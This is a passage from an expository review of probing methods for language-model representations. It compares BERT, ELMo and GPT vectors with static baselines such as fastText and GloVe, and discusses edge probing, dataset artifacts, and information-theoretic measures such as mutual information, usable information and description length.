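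*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) tests how well BERT vectors capture word meaning in six languages. It compares them with the older fastText vectors. Each word gets a single BERT vector, made either by feeding in the word alone or by averaging its vectors over 10 or 100 sentences. One task is to classify word pairs as synonyms, opposites, a kind and its category, a part and its whole, or unrelated.

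| Vectors | F1, English | F1, German |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.473 | 0.512 |
| FastText | 0.660 | 0.601 |
| Best from BERT | 0.722 | 0.682 |

The five classes were equally common, so guessing would score about 0.2. The random vectors' much higher scores must come from word identity, presumably because some words occur mostly in one kind of relation. FastText accounts for about half of BERT's improvement over random vectors in German and about three quarters in English, where BERT's improvement over random vectors is therefore about four times its improvement over fastText.

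In word translation, BERT can score above or below the baseline depending on which baseline is used. Vulić and colleagues learned a linear map between the vectors of two languages from 5,000 word pairs, then ranked candidate translations for 2,000 other words. Each word scores 1 if the right translation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the scores are averaged. For English and German, BERT's layer zero scored 0.310, an average over all its layers 0.542, and fastText 0.610. Averaging the layers therefore improved on layer zero by 0.23 but fell 0.07 short of fastText, a much simpler system. Vulić and colleagues caution that the training texts differed, and they suggest that a linear map may not suit BERT's vectors.

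In their translation experiments, the best vectors from multilingual BERT scored 0.277 on average over ten language pairs, compared with 0.410 for BERT models trained on one language each. If multilingual BERT's vectors also capture grammar less well, part of fastText's advantage in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' study of grammar in 36 languages came from the choice of a multilingual model.

More recent embedding models have a clearer lead over static vectors on some aspects of meaning. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, compared seven of them with published scores for static vectors. On SimLex-999, where people rated how similar word pairs are in meaning, the best model's correlation with the ratings was 0.69, against 0.42 for fastText and 0.44 for word2vec. On MEN, which covers relatedness of any kind, the gap was smaller, with 0.86 for the best model and 0.81 for fastText. Ranjan's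 explanation is that co-occurrence captures relatedness (as between "car" and "road") better than similarity (as between "car" and "automobile").

### Static vectors made from contextual ones

Vulić and colleagues' averaged vectors are static in the sense that each word has only one, but they come from a contextual model. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, studied this conversion in detail. They collected sentences $c_1, \dots, c_n$ containing a word $w$, ran each one through the model, and averaged the word's vectors at layer $\ell$:

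$$\bar{h}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(w, c_i).$$

Averaging worked much better than running the word alone, and more sentences helped. On a set of verb pairs, the 12-layer BERT's correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.30 with 10,000 sentences in total to 0.39 with a million, passing word2vec's 0.36. The best layer also moved from the first to the fourth. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this shift to greater variation between contexts in later layers, which takes more sentences to average out. They chose the best layer separately for each test, which favours BERT, but the 24-layer version beat word2vec and GloVe on all four tests even with the layer fixed in advance.

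Whether such an averaged vector counts as uncontextualised depends on what the baseline is for. Like a fastText vector, it is the same in every sentence, so it cannot indicate whether "bank" means a riverbank in a given sentence. But it is computed from the outputs of the model's own layers, and averaging removes only what varies between sentences, so it keeps whatever the layers usually add to the word. A gap over this baseline can therefore show what a particular sentence adds to the word's typical representation, but not what the layers add to their input.

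Other methods of making static vectors from transformers use less context. Ranjan describes WordLlama, which starts from a language model's embedding table, and Model2Vec, which runs each vocabulary item through a model separately. WordLlama's vectors come from layer zero, but a further trained step transforms them. Model2Vec's vectors contain what the layers compute from a word alone. Both methods avoid averaging over sentences, which, as *StaRSE* (2026) notes, requires many runs of the transformer before the table of vectors is ready.

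Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, measured how much the extraction method matters in newer models. They used linear probes on ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness, pleasantness and how quickly people recognise them. They ran each word alone, in the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 natural sentences whose vectors they averaged. Their score was R-squared minus the R-squared for shuffled labels. Adding context raised the median score by 0.112 over running words alone, and scores improved for all 58 properties. The averaged vectors scored higher than those from the fixed question.

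Some of this improvement comes from something other than information in the surrounding text. The fixed question is the same for every word, so it contains no information about any particular one. Any improvement it produces must come from helping the model process the word. Ranjan found an extreme case in voyage-3, a commercial embedding model whose correlation on SimLex-999 was −0.07 for bare words and 0.59 when the words followed "Represent the semantic concept:". A researcher who used bare words as a baseline could easily attribute to the sentence information that the model already had about the word. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's results, only the further improvement from the fixed question to the 50 sentences could come from information about the word in those sentences.

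Researchers disagree about whether averaged vectors count as uncontextualised or contextual. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) averages embeddings over 100 sentences and describes this as a way to "decontextualise" them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses averaged BERT vectors as a baseline, alongside GloVe, word2vec and fastText. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), however, treats an average over 50 sentences as a contextual representation and leaves out layer zero because it is not yet contextualised.

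The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier invented example, a probe for latitude had an R-squared of 0.30 at layer zero and 0.75 for city names in sentences. Averaging each city's vectors over 50 sentences might raise the score to 0.78 by cancelling out the variation between sentences. Against that baseline the gap would be −0.03, even though the model's layers had more than doubled the layer-zero score.

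## How much context adds in tests of grammar and meaning

The usual conclusion from a positive gap, that the surrounding text contributed something, rests on four premises:

1. The score on the baseline shows how well a probe of this kind can predict the label from word identity alone.
2. The probe on the contextual representation is of the same kind and has the same training and test items.
3. The second probe scores higher, by more than chance variation would explain.
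4. The layers could not have produced the improvement by processing the word on its own.

The contextual representation therefore contains information about the label that this kind of probe can use and that came from the surrounding text.

Researchers often leave the fourth premise unstated. It can fail for facts about names, as with Lyon's latitude. It is safer for labels that change with the sentence, because processing "love" on its own cannot reveal whether it is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

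Stronger conclusions need more assumptions. Saying that the model knows syntax assumes that the probe picks up grammatical structure, but the vector may only store which words are nearby. "Makes available" also does not mean "adds information" in the strict mathematical sense. And a model may never use the information a probe can read. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) probes three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, for semantic roles, such as who performs an action. Switching off the neurons tied to the "agent" role lowered performance by 8.3% in the model with 70 million parameters. In the model with 410 million, performance rose by 0.5%, well within the variation between runs.

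### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues compared contextual representations with uncontextualised embeddings on a wide range of tasks, using a method they called edge probing. Each item has one or two spans, each of one or more words, and a label for the single span or for the relation between the two. In a sentence about eating strawberry ice cream, the spans might be "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the label would mark the second as the thing eaten.

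The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors. It shrinks each vector to 256 numbers, takes a weighted average within each span, and joins the averages. A small network then computes a separate probability for each possible label.

They tested ELMo, two sizes of BERT, the first GPT, and CoVe, which takes its contextual vectors from a translation system. For each encoder, they trained the same kind of probe on the closest context-free vectors. For CoVe these were its GloVe inputs, and for the others they were the model's own layer zero or subword embeddings. Since the probe receives every word in both spans, this baseline uses more than the identity of a single word. It can predict from "spilled" and "the soup", for example, that the soup is what someone spilled. The gap between the contextual and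 baseline scores measures what the rest of the sentence and the word order add.

Constituent labelling means naming a phrase's type, and dependency labelling means naming a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject. Core roles cover who did something and to whom, while non-core roles cover things like purpose and cause. Proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether Mary, in "Mary pushed John", was aware of pushing him. In coreference, the probe predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and in relation classification, it predicts how two nouns are related, for example as cause and effect.

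| Task | ELMo, baseline → full | Gap | Errors removed | BERT-large, baseline → full | Gap | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 → 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% | 88.1 → 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 → 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% | 69.0 → 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 → 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% | 80.2 → 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Named entities | 92.0 → 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% | 91.8 → 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
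| Core roles | 73.6 → 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% | 76.3 → 94.6 | 18.3 | 77% |
| Non-core roles | 75.4 → 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% | 76.9 → 86.9 | 10.0 | 43% |
| Coreference | 75.3 → 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% | 75.7 → 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 80.1 → 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% | 79.6 → 85.8 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.1 → 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% | 81.6 → 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Winograd coreference | 54.3 → 53.5 | −0.8 | −2% | 53.0 → 61.4 | 8.4 | 18% |
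| Relation classification | 55.7 → 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% | 56.2 → 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

The scores are F1, and "errors" here means the distance from a perfect 100. The smaller BERT, with 12 layers instead of 24, scored 96.7 on part of speech, 93.6 on core roles and 54.9 on Winograd coreference.

Core and non-core roles have similar baseline scores, but ELMo raised the score for core roles more than twice as much. Core roles describe who did what to whom, which depends closely on grammar, since the subject of an English verb is usually the one acting. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encode syntax better than meaning, citing this contrast and the small gains for proto-roles and Winograd coreference.

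Context generally adds less in tests of meaning than in tests of grammar, but relation classification, a test of meaning, shows the largest gap in points between the contextual and baseline probes. Tenney and colleagues suspected that a single keyword settles many cases, such as "caused" for cause and effect. When they gave the baseline probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, this closed more than 70% of the gap. On coreference, ELMo improved on its baseline by 8.7 points and BERT-large by 15.7, so part of ELMo's weakness on meaning was specific to ELMo.

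The Winograd items are sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where the probe must decide whether "they" refers to the characters or the audiences. The two possible answers are equally common, so guessing gets about 50% right. ELMo's small loss is within the margin of error of about 3 points. BERT-large has a margin of about 6 because some of its five runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. Some of the failure may come from the small training set, which had about 1,800 items, compared with about 600,000 for semantic roles. But relation classification had a large gap with only 6,900 items.

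### Points and errors

The share of errors removed is the gap divided by the room that the baseline left for improvement. With $b$ for the baseline score and $s$ for the contextual one, the formula is

$$\frac{s - b}{100 - b}.$$

With ELMo, context removes 66% of the baseline's errors in part-of-speech tagging (6.3 / 9.6) and 50% in relation classification (22.1 / 44.3). Relation classification therefore gains far more points, but a smaller share of its errors is removed. The two rankings differ because the gap in points measures how much context matters across all items, including the many that the word alone already settles, while the share of errors removed measures how much context helps with what the word alone leaves unsettled.

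The second measure becomes unstable when scores are close to 100. A rise from 99.0 to 99.5 removes half the errors but changes only about one item in 200. The formula also assumes that a score of 100 is attainable. If 2% of the part-of-speech labels were wrong, and the highest realistic score were therefore 98, ELMo would have gained 6.3 of 7.6 possible points, or 83%.

Gaps are also hard to compare between models, because each model has its own baseline. On part of speech, BERT-large's gap is 2.5 points larger than ELMo's, mostly because BERT's baseline is weaker, and their final scores are almost equal. Averaged over the tasks, CoVe's gap is 9.0 points and ELMo's is 9.1, but CoVe reached only 78.1 and ELMo 84.4. ELMo started from a higher baseline, where each point is harder to gain, so the similar gaps don't show that context helps both models equally. Comparisons of gaps should therefore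 include the baselines.

### Baselines with some context

A gap over the lexical baseline could come from the next word or from a word twenty positions away. To separate these cases, Tenney and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the baseline probe so it could combine each word's layer-zero vector with those of its neighbours. Averaged over the tasks, the probe closed 72% of the gap between ELMo's layer zero and full ELMo with one word on either side, and 79% with two. The average gap was 9.1 points, so this leaves only about 2 points for everything further away.

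The average covers large differences between tasks. For constituents, the five-word window matched ELMo, so none of the 15.4-point gap required distant words. For coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles, the window fell further short. In dependency labelling, ELMo scored only 7 points lower on pairs of words separated by eight others than on adjacent words, while the scores of the probes with windows fell quickly with distance.

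These results show that nearby words are enough to achieve most of the improvement, but ELMo itself may not rely on them. The convolutional layer learned how to use nearby words from the task's labels, which ELMo didn't have during pretraining.

Tenney and colleagues also tested a randomised encoder, which kept ELMo's trained layer zero but replaced all the weights above it with random matrices that preserve vector lengths. This network mixes each word's information with its neighbours', and a probe can learn to undo some of the mixing. The randomised encoder clearly beat the lexical baseline, although training accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement on it. The randomised encoder satisfies all four premises of the standard inference, and the conclusion is true of it, since its vectors do make context available. But it has learned nothing above layer zero, so a claim about what a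 model has learned needs a comparison with a randomised encoder as well as with the lexical baseline.

### GloVe as the baseline

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) also trained linear probes on static GloVe vectors and on every layer of ELMo, GPT and BERT. Averaged over ten tasks, GloVe scored 59.9, ELMo 81.6 and BERT-large 85.1. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because it uses their best layer for each task and GloVe has only one set of vectors. This advantage is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between GloVe and BERT-large.

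The gap was especially large for prepositions. In "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel", "for" marks a duration, but elsewhere it can mark a purpose or a recipient. There are few prepositions and most have several uses, so the word alone is a poor guide to its role. The GloVe probe classified these roles correctly 41% of the time, and the BERT-large probe 79%.

BERT-large's layer zero averages 61.4 on the same ten tasks, close to GloVe's 59.9, so the choice between the two baselines makes little difference overall. It does matter for recognising named entities, where ELMo's layer zero scored 64.4 and GloVe 53.2, presumably because ELMo can use the spelling of names that were rare in its training data. On this task, ELMo's contextual representations score 18.5 points higher than its layer zero and 29.6 points higher than GloVe.

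The gap was negative on one task outside these ten, in which the probe had to decide whether two mentions refer to the same thing. The correct answer was yes for half of the pairs.

| Vectors | Coreference accuracy |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 73.0% |
| ELMo, layer zero | 72.9% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 71.3% |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 68.5% |
| ELMo, mix of all layers | 73.2% |
| BERT-large, layer zero | 73.8% |
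| BERT-large, best layer (21) | 81.1% |

ELMo's upper layers did worse than the word embeddings alone. These layers may still contain useful context, since adding it could have made the words' identities harder for a linear probe to read. The mix of layers makes up for this loss because it includes layer zero. Tenney and colleagues used such mixes throughout, which helps explain why their contextual representations almost never scored below the baseline.

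The mix also helps reconcile two results about random networks. Liu and colleagues tested an ELMo with no training at all. Its average scores over nine tasks were 52.1 for layer zero, 39.3 for the first contextual layer and 54.4 for the mix. For a linear probe, the random contextual layer alone was therefore much worse than layer zero. It helped only when the probe could also use layer zero, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiment.

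A low score may also be due to the probe. On detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4, and one with a hidden layer scored 47.5. Letting the probe combine vectors from across the sentence, with about as many parameters, added only another 1.5 points. Much of the information was evidently in each word's vector, but a linear probe could not extract it. Combining vectors helped more in identifying the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The hidden layer raised the score from 67.5 to 78.8, while combining vectors raised it to 85.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors lacked some of the information this task needs, since a probe could learn to gather it from the sentence.

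### What a word's vector reveals about its neighbours

In all these experiments the baseline had some success, which the researchers had to subtract. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, instead designed tasks on which the baseline would fail. They generated thousands of five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and tested what the vector of one word reveals about another, for example whether the vector for "questioned" shows if the subject is singular or plural. They used only past-tense verbs for this task because the form of a present-tense verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural ("the lawyer questions", "the lawyers question").

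As the baseline, the GloVe vector for "lawyers" was good at indicating that the word is plural, which confirmed that the word itself carries this information. GloVe vectors for the other words did no better than chance, so any success with those words' contextual vectors must come from context. The fourth premise also holds by design, because processing "questioned" alone cannot reveal whether there was one lawyer or several.

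GPT reads from left to right, so, as expected, its vectors for words before the subject noun predicted the noun's properties no better than chance. From the noun onward, its vectors predicted the subject's number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing) almost perfectly. BERT's vectors strongly predicted number and animacy throughout the sentence, but outside the noun they predicted gender with only about 75% accuracy. Most of the patterns survived when Klafka and Ettinger added words between the subject, verb and object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge".

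Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether the probe could pick the exact noun or verb from 30 candidates. Its accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, and they suggest that the vectors store general features of neighbouring words more strongly than the words' identities. The evidence for this is limited, since choosing among 30 candidates is harder than choosing between two.

Researchers have since repeated the check on large language models. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), probes on uncontextualised embeddings did well only when given the target word itself and performed at chance when given the other words. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses layer 1 as its baseline and reports that probes for four sentence patterns were near chance (25%) there and above 90% at layer 2. But with BERT's layers numbered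 from 1 to 12, layer 1 has already been through one round of attention. The jump therefore reflects what layer 2 adds to layer 1, and the comparison doesn't measure the word's own contribution.

### What later work changed

The edge-probing tasks are still used, for instance in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025). However, in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets that Tenney's and Liu's groups had used, and found that many test items also occur in the training data. They found that remembering the label from training is enough for 98% of the items in the main part-of-speech dataset, 71% in the main named-entity dataset, 32% for semantic roles and only 3% for relation classification.

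They then removed these items from the test sets and compared BERT with a randomised BERT. On part of speech, the score of a probe with one hidden layer fell from about 97% to 83% with the trained model and from about 80% to 28% with the random one, so the gap grew from 17 points to 55. *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) had already attributed the similar scores of very different representations on these tasks to biases in the datasets.

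Only part of the 55 points comes from context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole network, including layer zero, which Tenney and colleagues had kept. Their random model therefore also lost the similarities between words that help a probe with unfamiliar ones. The removal also leaves an unusually hard set of items, chosen so that memorisation fails on them. Still, the finding changes how one should read the original part-of-speech gap. ELMo's 6.3 points are an average over a test set in which most items can be tagged from the word alone, and the gap on the remaining items may be much larger.

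Other systems soon scored well on Winograd coreference, where Tenney and colleagues had found no clear gain from context. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount that in 2018 systems built on BERT did no better on a related test than always giving the most common answer. By May 2019 Kocijan's group had reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 Winograd problems, and in November another group reached 90.1%. These systems adjusted the language model for the task, while Tenney and colleagues had kept it frozen, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that finding no gain from context in a frozen model is weak evidence about what the same kind of model can do after further training. Kocijan and colleagues add that the high scores did not establish that the systems had common sense, although the test's inventors had expected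 that only a system with common sense could pass.

The contrast between grammar and meaning has lasted longer. *Holmes*, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, probed 59 language models on 208 datasets, using random-label controls to check the probes. The models still did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning or the structure of longer texts. Left-to-right models did worse than models like BERT, and even those with 70 billion parameters represented individual words less consistently than a BERT-type model with 110 million. Some of this weakness may come from the choice of layer, because *Holmes* probed only the last one. Liu and colleagues had found that probes usually work best on a transformer's middle layers, and the last layer of a left-to-right model is used to predict the next word.

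## Whether the gap measures information

Researchers often describe a gap as the information that a model has added to a word. Pimentel and colleagues took this description literally and reached an awkward conclusion: a perfect probe would find the same gap for every model, because it would measure the language and not the model. Pimentel and colleagues start from four premises:

1. How much a representation encodes about a property is the mutual information between the two.
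2. Processing a representation cannot increase its mutual information with anything else.
3. Every contextual vector is unique: no two sentences share one, and neither do two positions in the same sentence.
4. A static vector depends only on the word type.

They deduce from these that a contextual vector contains at least as much information about the property as any static vector for the same word, and that the vectors of a whole sentence contain exactly as much as the sentence itself.

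### Mutual information and gain

The entropy of a word's tag $T$, written $H(T)$, is the average of $-\log_2 p(t)$ and measures in bits how uncertain the tag is to someone who knows nothing about the word. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector $R$. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

In a hypothetical language with two words, half of all tokens are "the", always a determiner, and the other half are "love", a noun as often as a verb. The entropy of a tag is 1.5 bits. Knowing the word leaves no uncertainty about the tag of "the" and 1 bit about the tag of "love", an average of 0.5 bits, so the word's mutual information with the tag is 1 bit. If the sentence always determines whether "love" is a noun or a verb, its mutual information with the tag is the full 1.5 bits.

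To compare a contextual vector with a static one, Pimentel and colleagues define a control function $c$ that strips the context from the vector in two steps. A function called id maps the vector back to its word type $W$, and a look-up $e$ then replaces the type with its fastText vector or its one-hot vector. Together, $c(R) = e(\text{id}(R))$. The gain is what the contextual vector has beyond this:

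$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ cancels out. In the tiny language, the gain over word identity is 0.5 bits if the vector reflects the whole sentence.

Nobody can calculate these entropies directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag in every sentence. A probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit, because it equals the true conditional entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives the best estimate, however large that probe is. This contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they don't learn the task themselves. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, it doesn't matter whether the probe learned the task or the representation encoded the answer.

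### The proof

The second premise is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function $f$,

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;f(R)).$$

Someone who has $R$ can compute $f(R)$, so any prediction possible from $f(R)$ is also possible from $R$. If $f$ is reversible, they can also compute $R$ from $f(R)$, so both allow the same predictions.

Because each contextual vector is unique, it belongs to only one word in one sentence, so there is a function that maps it back to the word type. Applying the inequality twice, once for this function and once for the look-up, gives

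$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;W) \ge I(T;e(W)).$$

The gain can therefore never be negative. The second result follows in the same way. The model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tag than the sentence does. The vectors are unique to each sentence, so one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The sentence therefore cannot contain more information about the tag than the vectors do, and the two amounts must be equal.

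If the third premise holds, a single BERT vector is enough for the reconstruction. With perfect probes, the gain over word identity is then $I(T;S) - I(T;W)$, where $S$ is the sentence. This formula does not depend on the representation, so in the tiny language the gain would be 0.5 bits for BERT, for RoBERTa and for a network that has learned nothing. The gain measures how much the sentence helps to determine a word's tag, which is a property of the language.

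### Are the vectors really unique?

Pimentel and colleagues supported the third premise with a counting argument. There are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two different sentences would be extremely unlikely to share a vector. This shows that a model can give different sentences different vectors, but not that it does.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a left-to-right transformer gives any two different prompts different final vectors with probability one. The weight settings that would give both prompts the same vector form a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The result therefore holds for untrained networks with random weights as well as for trained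 ones. The researchers also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. They reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors in one layer of GPT-2.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no coincidences in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or when vectors were rounded to 8 bits, but found a few when they were rounded to 4 bits. The proof also doesn't cover BERT, which uses context from both sides.

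In left-to-right models the third premise is false as stated, because "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love thy neighbour". Most of the argument still holds. The vector determines the word type, so the gain cannot be negative, and the vectors of the whole sentence together determine the sentence. But a single vector determines only the text up to its own position, so a perfect probe on one vector would measure how much the preceding words help to determine the tag.

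The premise is therefore well supported, but it guarantees very little about how useful the vectors are. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors in the first layer were 0.001 apart. A difference that small preserves as much mutual information as a large one.

### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. They wanted the strongest possible probes, so they trained 50 neural networks with different sizes and settings for each estimate. They kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of each word and the word it depends on.

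| Language | Training words | Tag uncertainty left by one-hot | By fastText | By BERT | BERT's gain over fastText, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
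| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

All figures are in bits except the training words, which are for the tagging task. The gains are calculated from unrounded values.

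BERT beat fastText in only five languages on part-of-speech tagging, but in all eleven on dependency labelling, where its largest gain was in English. Pimentel and colleagues report that gain as 12% of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty about an English label. But fastText had left only 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of that, so the gain looks small or large depending on the denominator. They concluded that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of the syntactic information in contextual vectors, because most tags can be predicted from the word alone.

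### How a gain that cannot be negative comes out negative

The estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, and each of them includes its probe's penalty:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{G} + \text{KL}_{\text{static}} - \text{KL}_{\text{contextual}}.$$

If the probe on BERT's vectors falls further short of perfect prediction than the probe on fastText's, the difference lowers the estimated gain from BERT. In Turkish the estimate was 0.23 − 0.36 = −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, so BERT's probe must have fallen short by at least 0.13 bits more than fastText's, leaving aside chance variation in the test set.

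A shortage of training data may be one cause, but it cannot be the only one, because the gain was positive in Marathi with 3,000 training words and negative in Finnish with 163,000. FastText's use of spelling may also matter, since Turkish, Finnish, Basque, Tamil and Telugu all mark grammar with long strings of suffixes. Korean does too, however, and it had the largest gain.

Positive estimates are no more reliable. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so no static vector can contain more information about the tag. Yet fastText appeared to contain more information than one-hot vectors, by 0.25 bits in English and 0.65 bits in Turkish. Both differences must come from the probes, which cannot use one-hot vectors to tag unfamiliar words.

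The Turkish figures give an upper bound on the true gain. Using only the word, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the rest of the sentence can remove at most about 0.23 bits. BERT's estimated gain over one-hot vectors was 0.52 bits, so more than half of that gain was an artefact that arose because the one-hot probe had difficulty with the task.

The size of the penalties is unknown, so nobody can subtract them. Better probes on both sides reduce them, but even if they disappeared, the result would measure the language. Pimentel and colleagues recognised that researchers might instead want to know how easy it is to extract a property from a representation, and called for a rigorous definition of ease.

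### Information that a probe can use

Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the first premise. They argue that the data-processing inequality shows mutual information is the wrong goal for probing. They compare a document with an encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, since each can be converted into the other, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. They also imagine a model that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. These numbers satisfy the uniqueness premise, so they have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do. A researcher therefore needs a different measure to show that BERT does more than number sentences.

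Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

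Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$ after receiving $x$. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive nothing. Usable information is the reduction:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include some that ignore the input. If the family contains all possible functions, usable information equals mutual information. For linear predictors of a number, such as a latitude, it equals R-squared times the number's variance, so the definition also covers gaps in R-squared.

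Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, $a$ for whether the subject is plural and $b$ for whether the verb is plural, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is whether subject and verb agree. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than guess, because neither number is correlated with the label, so the usable information is zero. If a layer then adds the product $ab$ to the vector, a linear probe can compute agreement as $1 - a - b + 2ab$, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

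If the score is cross-entropy, the gap estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to T),$$

as Hewitt and colleagues point out, where $B$ is the baseline vector. Neither term can be negative, but their difference can, because the baseline may present the property in a form that suits the probes better. A negative gap then no longer has to be an error.

With this solution, the result depends on the choice of family. In the agreement example, a probe with a hidden layer could compute the product itself, so the model's layer would add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores a property, and deliberately don't say which family is correct. But some restriction is essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for causal abstraction, a method that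 matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. If the matching functions can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they found a perfect match even for language models whose weights were still random.

Researchers have since applied the idea of usable information beyond probing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, without choosing a label to predict. They use the measure to explain why synthetic training data can be useful even though, by the data-processing inequality, it contains no new information.

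### Counting the effort of learning

Usable information depends on the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of finding it in the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

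In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the dataset is complete. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ labels in the first of $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_k)},$$

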